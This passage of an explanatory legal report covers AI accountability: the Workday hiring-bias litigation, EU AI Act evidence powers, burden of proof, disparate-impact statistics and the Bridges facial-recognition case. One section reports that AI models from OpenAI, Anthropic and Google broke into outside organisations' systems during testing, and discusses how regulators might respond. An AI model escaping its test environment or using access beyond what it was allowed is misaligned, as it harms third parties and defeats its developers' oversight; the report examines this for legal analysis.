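Workday pointed out that employers can switch the AI features off and that the effects may differ between employers. Lin replied that the collective includes only people whose applications the AI had processed. She treated the recommendation system as one "unified policy", like a national company's promotion policy that harms women in some regions but not in others. If an employer alone chose the criteria, Workday would be like the spreadsheet maker, and the applicant would be outside the collective. Many products probably fall between these two cases, with the vendor training the model and the customer adjusting what it looks for.

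Preliminary certification has a low threshold, and its only direct consequence is that possible members receive notice of the case. Workday can later use evidence about how its tools work to ask the court to break up the collective.

The most recent large ruling came on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's anti-discrimination law, even for people outside California who applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Workday had not disputed that it designed, trained and controlled the tools there. For these claims, where the vendor runs its tools can therefore matter as much as where the employer hires.

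Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, including gaps in employment history. The plaintiff is a cancer survivor with asthma. The rejected applicant in the invented example would have a similar complaint, but about sex rather than disability. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says the allegations are false and that its technology considers only job qualifications. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law.

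After almost four years, no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate, but one trial court has held that a vendor can be a proper defendant. Employers don't avoid liability by buying tools from a vendor. Sellers quotes a lawyer's warning that the EEOC will hold them liable for their vendors' mistakes.

### When the model changes after the complaint

Suppose the applicant complains in March and the vendor removes the penalty for gaps in April. A claim for compensation depends on the March version, because it produced her score, but if she wants an order that stops the practice, the court has to look at what the vendor runs now. The plaintiffs in Mobley want both. A vendor that overwrites its old weights can make the compensation claim harder to decide, although stored scores may survive. The system can also change while the weights stay the same. For example, an employer that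 moves its cut-off from 40 to 60 changes who is rejected.

The closest actual ruling concerns HiredScore, a company whose AI features Workday acquired after Mobley had sued. Workday called HiredScore "a separate product", as PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports, and wanted to exclude applicants screened with its features from the collective. Lin included them in July 2025. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports that she left any material differences between the scoring algorithms for a later stage, when Workday can challenge the collective. For now, the plaintiffs can continue to sue over a function, the screening of applicants, even as the software that performs it changes. They may lose that ability if the algorithms turn out to have little in common.

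The AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. A customer that makes one takes over the provider's duties, so the logistics company could become a provider if it reworked the scorer itself.

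Providers can also avoid scrutiny by replacing a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, makes this point in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) about the Act's power to take models off the market. Providers can answer that they have shut the model down and now use a different one. That answer is weaker against a finding about conduct, such as releasing a model without testing it, because a newer model does not change what the company did.

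### When a platform builds the model in

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The investigation concerns Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, which users had allegedly used to make sexualised images of real people. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, including the spread of manipulated sexual images, some of which may amount to child sexual abuse material. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before launching functions that critically affect the platform's risks.

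The Commission is judging X's conduct as a platform. X could breach the duty to send an assessment even if Grok had never produced an illegal image. An illegal image would be a reason to look closely at the assessment, but would not prove on its own that it was inadequate. When it opened the proceedings, the Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised". X could reduce the risk without retraining the model, for example by blocking edits to photographs of real people. A small firm using the same model for its internal paperwork would not have these duties.

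### When a model does harm before release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Soares reports that Google disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. By then, lawyers were disputing whether the AI Act applied.

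The case against rests mainly on the Act's wording. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during testing as putting an agent into service, and that the law's drafters had not foreseen escapes of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the interview. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Those concepts are hard to apply to an agent that escapes from a test, because it has no customers.

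The Commission's side has offered two arguments, one about a model's effects and one about timing. An unnamed official told Euronews that the AI Office will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On timing, the Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement.

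The argument about effects makes sense as policy, but the Act's text supports it less, because the exemption depends on when the activity happens, not on what it causes. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and no one intended the system to break into Hugging Face.

The argument about time looks stronger, at least for a model that the company already sells or later releases, because its provider has duties and the dispute is only about how far back they apply. The argument is weaker for a model that never reaches the market. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model, so the answer may differ among them.

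The Commission could also base its case on the company's precautions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Gori raises a similar point about EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A developer's claim that it never wanted the escape may not be enough if regulators can examine what it did to prevent one. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption, but it would not have to describe an escaped agent as a product.

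The choice of what to judge affects the remedy. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, which achieves little if the model was never on sale. A fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales can still work in that case. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected a decision on formal proceedings that month or in January.

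## Who must prove what, and with which evidence

The AI Office can demand records from OpenAI and Anthropic and fine them for misleading answers. The rejected applicant in the invented example has her own résumé, an unanswered application, and a suspicion about employment gaps. Courts, regulators and ombudsmen have different rules on proof, so where she takes her complaint determines whether that is enough to start with.

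### Burden and standard of proof

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if a fact remains unproved. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be. Suppose the standard is "more likely than not", and a judge who has heard all the evidence thinks it exactly as likely as not that the gap kept the applicant out of the top 200. Neither side has met the standard, so whichever of them has the burden, the applicant or the employer, loses on this point.

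A *prima facie case* is evidence strong enough to require an answer from the other side. It takes less than final proof, but without it the claim fails and the employer doesn't have to explain anything.

| Setting | Who has to show what | How convincing it must be |
|---|---|---|
| US civil courts | The applicant proves discrimination; if she proves disparate impact, the employer has to justify the practice | More likely than not |
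| EU equality law | The applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination; the employer then has to prove there was none | National law decides |
| GDPR | The organisation has to be able to demonstrate that it complies | The authority or national court decides |
| Audit | The auditor gathers enough evidence for the conclusion | Reasonable assurance (a low risk of a wrong conclusion) or limited assurance (less checking) |
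| Ombudsman | Usually no fixed burden; the ombudsman investigates | The ombudsman's own assessment |

In a US disparate impact case, the employer has to justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. In an intentional discrimination case, the employer only has to put forward a legitimate reason, and the applicant still has to persuade the court that discrimination was the real reason. This is harder for applicants than the European rule. But US applicants have a better chance of getting the evidence, because they have *discovery*, a stage before trial when each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and data. Most European countries have much weaker versions of it.

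The GDPR's *accountability* duty covers all of its basic principles, including fairness. A data protection authority can ask the logistics company to show that it handles applicants' data fairly, and having no evidence can itself be a breach. In December 2023, after hackers had taken data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. People who claim compensation must still prove that they suffered damage, and regulators can fine only intentional or negligent breaches.

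An auditor giving reasonable assurance states that the scores met the criteria, while an auditor giving limited assurance states only that they found nothing to suggest the scores didn't. Both conclusions depend on how much access the client gave.

### How the burden shifts in Europe

The EU's directives on discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics have almost identical rules on the burden of proof. For the résumé scorer, they would work like this:

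1. The applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. National law may allow her to use statistics.
2. The court considers these facts together and decides whether they support the presumption.
3. If they do, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. It could show that its use of the scores does not put women at a disadvantage, or that penalising gaps is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.
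4. If the employer's evidence leaves the matter open, the employer loses.

The two companies hold most of the facts that the applicant needs for the first step. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, had this problem when a company twice rejected her for a software developer job without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person who got the job.

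In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU equality law gave Meister, a rejected job applicant, no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. But the court added that a company's refusal to give any access to such information can help support a presumption of discrimination, and that national courts must make sure such refusals don't defeat the law's purpose. The German court could also consider that the company never interviewed Meister, even though it did not dispute her expertise.

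Meister still lost in April 2013, when Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the company's silence and the other facts were not enough for a presumption. A company that discloses nothing therefore takes a risk, but its refusal does not automatically shift the burden of proof.

A company's failure to provide evidence can also matter after it has started to defend itself. The electricity company CHEZ mounted its meters on pylons six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, but at 1.70 metres in other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the mostly Roma district, could not read her meter and thought the company was overcharging her. CHEZ said it had placed the meters that high because of tampering and illegal connections. When a Bulgarian court asked for proof, the company provided none and said both were common knowledge.

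The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) lists facts that the Bulgarian court could weigh:

- CHEZ mounted meters this high only in districts known to be mostly Roma.
- According to Bulgaria's equality body, the company had said in other cases that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering.
- It had not produced evidence of any tampering.
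- It had applied the practice for many years to everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with anything.

If these facts supported a presumption, CHEZ would have to prove that it had introduced and kept the practice only for objective reasons unrelated to ethnic origin. The Court of Justice did not decide whether CHEZ had discriminated, because in this procedure it interprets EU law and the national court applies it.

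An employer that uses scoring software could easily end up in the same position as CHEZ. Its managers may find it obvious that people with long gaps make worse supervisors, but if nobody has checked, they will have no evidence to offer once the burden shifts to them. This gives the employer a reason to test the software, but a test that finds a disparity could also help an applicant establish her initial facts. I expect that risk to matter more to companies that think applicants will rarely get past the first step.

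### What each kind of evidence can show

The journalist's test with paired résumés is an example of what lawyers call *situation testing*, which Lütz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Gender Equality and algorithmic discrimination*, raises as a possible approach when other evidence is scarce. The test is good evidence that a four-year gap causes a 20-point penalty, but it does not show how the penalty affects women. Suppose 30% of the women who apply have such a gap, and 10% of the men. The penalty then lowers the women's average score by 6 points and the men's by 2. That 4-point difference may change who gets into the top 200, depending on how close the scores are near the cutoff.

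Outside testers may also have used a different version of the software or different settings. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, treats failure rates from output-only tests as lower bounds, because some failures are visible only from inside the model. But a test can also overstate the failure rate if it uses inputs that rarely occur in practice.

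Logs can show an application's score, when the software produced it, and whether anybody opened the file, but usually not why the model gave a score of 41 or what a recruiter was thinking. Internal documents are better evidence of what people knew. If an engineer warned about employment gaps in an email and a manager released the product anyway, the email could be very damaging in a dispute about intent or negligence. The email is weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because the engineer may have been wrong.

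Training data can show how a model might have learned to penalise résumé gaps, for example if the vendor's earlier customers rarely hired people who had them. But the model may not have learned that pattern, so somebody still has to run the model to check. Source code shows which information the model receives and any rules that a programmer wrote by hand, but it doesn't show a learned penalty, which is spread across many of the model's weights. The weights are useful mainly because they let an expert run as many test résumés as necessary through the exact version that scored the applicant.

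Judges mostly need experts to interpret such material, and some way to check those experts. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case, an expert on damages had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check calculations. The court put a similar question to Copilot on three of its own computers and got three slightly different answers. The differences were a good reason to ask how the expert had tested the tool, though they did not establish an error rate.

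A complaint is evidence of what happened to one person. Many complaints may help an investigator decide where to look, but they don't measure how common the problem is, because people who complain are not a random sample. A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system is fair, since many applicants never learn that software scored them.

### Who can demand the evidence

The companies hold most of the stronger evidence, and the AI Act gives public authorities some power to obtain it. The marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes these powers as they stand after the July amendment.

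Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where they need it for their work. To get the source code, an authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. If the missing information concerns the general-purpose model the system is built on, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

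Article 77 applies to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies. They could originally request documentation themselves, but now have to go through the market surveillance authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. If the documents don't settle whether there was a breach, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely.

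In April 2026, while the amendment was still a proposal, Lütz said this change would reduce these bodies' power. It at least adds a step, and it fits badly with a 2024 EU directive on equality bodies, which Lütz quotes. The directive's recitals acknowledge that victims often lack the evidence, and call for equality bodies to be able to get it.

The AI Office has extra powers over the systems it supervises itself, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can order a company to explain a system and keep data, which should make it harder to overwrite an old version after a complaint. A company that refuses to provide information after a formal decision can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

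None of this gives the rejected applicant a right to see the evidence. She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take her complaint into account but must also protect the companies' confidential information. The Act's high-risk duties, including the vendor's duty to keep documentation, do not start until December 2027.

People who suffer physical harm will soon be in a stronger position because the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day. Governments have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

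Suppose an app uses a model to recommend insulin doses, and a patient who follows its advice ends up in hospital. He has to prove that the app was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If he presents enough to make his claim plausible, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can make the company present the evidence in a form that people can understand.
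- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes that the app was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence. It does the same if he shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- **Presumed cause.** Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
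- **Excessive difficulty.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. But an app maker that withholds evidence faces a presumption against it, whereas in Meister's case the Court of Justice of the European Union treated an employer's refusal to disclose information as only one possible factor.

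The rejected applicant can't use these rules to claim for the lost job, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with disclosure rules that could have helped in cases of hiring discrimination, but Lütz lists it as withdrawn.

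### When a log can answer a legal question

Getting hold of a log is only useful if it contains the right facts. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes an *evidentiary-adequacy criterion* for yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. A record can answer such a question only if it includes two things:

- *Typing*, which places each event in the relevant legal category. For example, the record has to show that the data was of a protected kind.
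- The *relation* on which the answer depends. This could be that one message derived from another, or that somebody's authority was still valid when they used it.

For a small example, suppose another employer uses the résumé scorer and sends out rejections by email. Its log has two entries for one applicant:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:09 | Model gives application 883 a score of 41 |
| 14:02:11 | Account R7 changes status to "rejected"; action permitted |

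The legal question is whether a person could have intervened before the rejection went out. R7 could be a recruiter with the authority to overrule scores and 24 hours to reverse each rejection before the software sends it, or an automated script that sends the email immediately. The two log entries fit both cases, so they don't settle the question. The log needs to identify R7 as a person or a script (typing), and to connect the decision with the authority to overrule it and the time available (relation). Making the log tamper-proof would not help, because these facts were never recorded in it.

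Janssen claims only that these features are necessary. A record with both can still be false or incomplete. Part of the argument is true almost by definition, since nobody can settle a question from a record that lacks the facts that determine the answer. How often real logs lack those facts is an empirical question. Janssen has designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which three panels of experts would get the same cases, one panel with plain logs, one with logs that include relations, and one with logs that have both features.

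The criterion excludes fairness, transparency, robustness, non-discrimination and explainability. Janssen's reason is that these are evaluative or statistical properties of many decisions, not facts about particular events. One applicant's record, however detailed, cannot show whether women do worse than men overall. This seems right for the principles themselves, but some duties that come from them would still fit the criterion. For example, an employer's duty to tell an applicant about the software before scoring her comes from transparency, but whether the employer told her is a yes-or-no question about an event.

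Courts are also less demanding than the criterion. They can combine a log with other evidence, such as a recruiter's testimony that R7 is her account, and they only need to reach the standard of proof. A gap of two seconds makes it unlikely that anyone read the résumé between the score and the rejection, although the log does not rule out a later review. According to Janssen, a record with neither feature can raise a suspicion but cannot establish a finding. In a European discrimination case, a suspicion supported by enough facts may shift the burden of proof to the employer, who must then make its case despite the gaps in the log.

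### Process where error rates are missing

Williams examined court rules, judicial policies, bar association reports and training materials from New York on how lawyers, judges and people without lawyers may use AI. These documents do not address whether a model breaches a principle, but writing them required similar evidence. To decide how carefully to check an AI tool's work, a lawyer has to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely somebody is to notice them.

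Training materials tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has a known error rate, and one guide tells legal aid organisations to define their own measures, including error rates. For most legal tasks, though, nobody has shared figures that a lawyer could rely on. Williams found that the institutions instead prescribe procedures: written policies, training, small private trials, advice from specialists, and human review that the lawyer certifies by signing. The court system's approval of an AI tool means that the tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular task.

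A procedure can exist and still fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. Review also catches some errors much more easily than others. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft shows that the tool left out an important precedent. Similarly, recruiters who read only the top 200 résumés may notice a weak candidate ranked 12th but will never see a strong one ranked 900th.

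Williams identifies software that finds relevant documents in a lawsuit as one legal use of AI with good measurements. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade. The documents form a fixed set, people can label a sample correctly at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so a measured rate shows whether the software meets it. Drafting a legal brief has none of these advantages.

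Résumé screening is closer to document search than to drafting. The logistics company has a fixed set of 2,000 applications and can count how many women and men its recruiters considered. It can't easily find out who would have been a good supervisor, so the accuracy of the scores is hard to measure, but it can compare selection rates without that information. An employer that offers only policies and training certificates as evidence therefore has a weaker excuse than a lawyer who can't state the error rate of a drafting tool.

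Whether records of a company's process can reasonably substitute for evidence of outcomes depends on what the law requires. If the law requires a company to test a system before release or assign a trained person to oversee it, records of doing so are direct evidence of compliance. But they prove very little about whether hiring software puts women at a disadvantage, because a company can keep excellent records and still interview women at half the rate of men. Where nobody can yet measure the outcome, it seems reasonable for a regulator to use these records to find that the company took care, but not that its software is fair.

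Some process records are also more informative than others. A signature shows that a review took place, while a count of how often recruiters overruled the score gives some idea of what the review achieved. But Williams points out that when reviewers accept most of a tool's output, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient. An investigator could tell which by adding résumés with deliberately wrong scores to the pile and counting how many of those scores the recruiters correct.

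## Fairness: how discrimination by a model is found

Unequal selection rates are only one thing people mean when they call a model unfair. The rejected applicant could make at least four claims about the résumé scorer.

| Claim | What it means | What it might be for the résumé scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Different treatment | The system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic | The model receives each applicant's sex and scores women lower |
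| Disparate impact | A neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group without sufficient justification | The model penalises employment gaps, which more women have |
| Unequal error rates | The system makes more mistakes about one group than about another | It overlooks half of the women who would do the job well, but only 40% of such men |
| Failure to check | An organisation did not take reasonable steps to find out whether the system was biased | Neither company ever compared women's scores with men's |

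Equality laws generally prohibit the first two. They rarely mention error rates, so these serve mostly as evidence for another claim. A failure to check is unlawful only where a law requires the organisation to check, but in that case the applicant could win without proving that the software is biased.

### Different treatment

Different treatment is *direct discrimination* under EU law, and an employer can rarely justify it. In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found something similar in a lender's credit-scoring method. According to Chatham House, the lender had refused someone credit without looking at that person's own payment behaviour, relying instead on statistics about other people's defaults and on criteria such as gender, first language, age and residential area. The tribunal ruled the refusal discriminatory and prohibited the lender from using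 the method.

The finding concerned the scoring method itself and needed little statistical evidence, because the lender had used protected characteristics as inputs. A more careful company leaves them out, but other inputs can stand in for them. Lütz gives the example of a "talent score" that falls if a candidate has worked part-time, taken more than a month of family leave or earned a low salary. Women would probably score lower on average, even though the system never receives anyone's sex. Lütz classes this as indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify.

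In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the way the delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders was indirectly discriminatory. Higher-ranked riders could choose their shifts earlier, and the system lowered riders' rankings for missing a shift, regardless of the reason. The case was about riders who went on strike, but Lütz points out that the same ranking would hurt people who refuse shifts because they care for relatives, and that most of these people are women.

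### Showing a disparity

The American version of the test began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the company's good intentions were no defence. Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). An applicant now has to show a disparity, and the employer then has to justify the practice. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

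Suppose the logistics company also uses the résumé scorer to hire forklift drivers in the United States. The company invites 120 of 400 male applicants to interview (30%) and 21 of 100 female applicants (21%). The *impact ratio* is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

The usual benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their *four-fifths guideline*, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80, such as the one in the forklift round, as evidence of adverse impact.

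But a gap of this size could also be due to chance. A two-proportion test divides the gap by its standard error, which depends on the overall selection rate (141 of 500, or 28.2%) and the size of each group:

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √[0.282 × 0.718 × (1/400 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.79

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. If the process selected men and women at the same rate, about 7% of recruitment rounds would still show a gap at least this large in either direction. American courts usually look for a z of about 2, or a p-value below about 0.05, so the round narrowly misses the usual level of statistical significance, although it fails the four-fifths guideline.

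| Recruitment round | Men invited | Women invited | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift drivers | 120 of 400 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 | 1.79 |
| Three more women invited | 120 of 400 (30%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Ten times the applicants | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| Very large employer, small gap | 12,000 of 40,000 (30%) | 2,800 of 10,000 (28%) | 0.93 | 3.9 |

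With ten times the applicants and the same rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten million rounds. The very large employer, by contrast, passes the four-fifths guideline comfortably, but its gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

The two measures disagree because the ratio depends only on the size of the gap, while z also depends on how many people applied. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. This gives an investigator some discretion. A company that reports only one of the two figures may have picked the one that makes it look better.

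The applicant also has to show that a particular practice caused the disparity, since it could have another cause, such as fewer of the women having a forklift licence. If her expert can run the model, the expert could check this by removing the penalty for gaps, scoring all 500 résumés again and filling the same 141 places. If the places then went to 113 men and 28 women, which is 28% of each group, the penalty would account for practically all of the disparity. Title VII lets her challenge the whole process as one practice if she can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This could help her if the model's inputs interact in complicated ways.

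### Justification and alternatives

The employer can then raise a defence of business necessity. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds. This requirement excludes more women than men, so it is lawful only if the business needs it. A removals firm might be able to prove that need, but a call centre could not.

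The employer using the résumé scorer needs evidence that people with employment gaps do worse as forklift drivers. The vendor may have found such a pattern in its earlier customers' job ratings, but those ratings may describe other jobs or come from supervisors who disliked interrupted careers. In the second case, the model predicts the supervisors' opinions better than it predicts job performance. The Guidelines describe methods for *validating* a selection procedure, such as comparing employees' test scores with measures of their later performance. An employer that has properly validated the scorer for the forklift job has a much better defence than one that relies on the vendor's general accuracy figure.

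Even a justified practice can be unlawful if the applicant shows that another would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it. This may be easier to show with software than with traditional tests, because a vendor can train many versions of a model cheaply. Suppose that scores correlate with later job ratings at 0.32 when the model is trained without a penalty for gaps between groups, and at 0.31 with one. The employer would find it hard to explain why it needs the version without the penalty. But Title VII does not specify how much accuracy an employer has to give up, so a fall from 0.32 to 0.25 would be open to dispute.

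The alternative must also be lawful. Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot add ten points to every woman's score, although the vendor can retrain the model so that it no longer uses employment gaps as an input.

### When error rates disagree

The forklift figures do not show whether the software made more mistakes about women. Suppose that 200 of the 400 men and 35 of the 100 women were suitable for the job, and that the software invited only suitable people. It invited 120 of the 200 suitable men and 21 of the 35 suitable women, which is 60% in both cases. The impact ratio is still 0.70, but the error rates for suitable men and women are equal.

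Suppose instead that 42 of the women would have done the job well. The selection figures stay the same, but the software selected only half of these women, compared with 60% of the capable men, so its error rates now disadvantage women too.

The two measures conflict whenever good candidates are more common in one group. Let *b* be the share of a group who would do the job well, *t* the share of those people whom the software selects, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it selects. Then:

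selection rate = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the selection rates must differ too, unless *t* equals *f*. A model with equal *t* and *f* is useless because it selects good and bad candidates at the same rate. In the example with 35 good women, the company could equalise the selection rates by inviting nine more women. Even if all nine were good, it would have found 30 of the 35 good women (86%) but still only 60% of the good men.

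A model can be fair on one measure and unfair on another, with the same data. Equality law mostly starts from selection rates, and error rates become relevant when the employer tries to justify a disparity in those rates. Error rates are easier to measure in facial recognition than in hiring, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events. Cameras scanned the crowd, and software called NeoFace Watch compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. When it found a possible match, it alerted an officer. The police may have scanned about 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were not on a watchlist.

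Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was twice near police facial recognition cameras, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He asked the courts to rule that the police had acted unlawfully, and lost on every point in 2019. On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors*. Two of the three concerned privacy. The rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on a watchlist, and the police's data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe the right to private life. Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges considered the effect on him minor and the potential benefits great.

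The last successful ground was about bias. Under the *public sector equality duty* in the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns process, not outcome. An authority must fulfil it before and while it carries out a policy, cannot delegate it, and may have to get information it lacks. The duty requires only reasonable steps.

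The lower court had seen no breach, partly because there was no reason to think that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal agreed about the evidence but thought this reasoning "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that authorities don't overlook problems they have not yet noticed. The judges also rejected the other answers that the police had relied on:

- **Human review.** Two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that this safeguard had nothing to do with whether the police had investigated the software.
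- **An officer's statistics.** Constable Dominic Edgell had reviewed the alerts and seen no bias.
- **The manufacturer's assurances.** A witness from the supplier's group of companies stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the details were a commercial secret. The court found this understandable, but held that it did not discharge the police's own duty.
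- **The trial.** The police were only testing the system. The judges thought it was, if anything, more important to gather such information before or during a trial.

Edgell's figures are a good example of evidence that looks relevant but cannot settle the question. The software produced 290 alerts in the period he reviewed:

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
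| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

A larger share of the alerts about women were false than of those about men, but a number of these false alerts involved just two women whose faces had unusually generic features. The more serious problem is that nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras, because the system deleted the faces that didn't match. If it had scanned 50,000 men and 50,000 women, it would have wrongly flagged 0.25% of the men and 0.17% of the women, so men would have been worse off. If it had scanned 75,000 men and 25,000 women, it would have wrongly flagged 0.17% of the men and 0.34% of the women, so women would have been about twice as likely to face a false alert.

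Two experts disagreed about what the manufacturer's account of its training data proved. The judges considered it inappropriate to choose between them in this type of case. They found that the police had not taken enough care, because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges did not find that the software was biased, and the Court of Appeal said in its press summary that there was no clear evidence that it was.

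*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the Bridges case as a question of whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm and prove whether it discriminates. This matters a great deal when the vendor keeps its data secret. Bridges could easily prove that the police had not looked for bias, though he could never have proved that the algorithm was biased.

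The court only declared that the police had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that this was enough. South Wales Police did not appeal and has since reintroduced the technology, according to Chatham House. In 2023 the UK's National Physical Laboratory published tests of a later version on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity were known. It found no statistically significant difference in false matches at the setting it recommended, but more false matches for Black people at lower settings. The police could therefore have obtained the missing evidence, and the result depended on how they configured the system.

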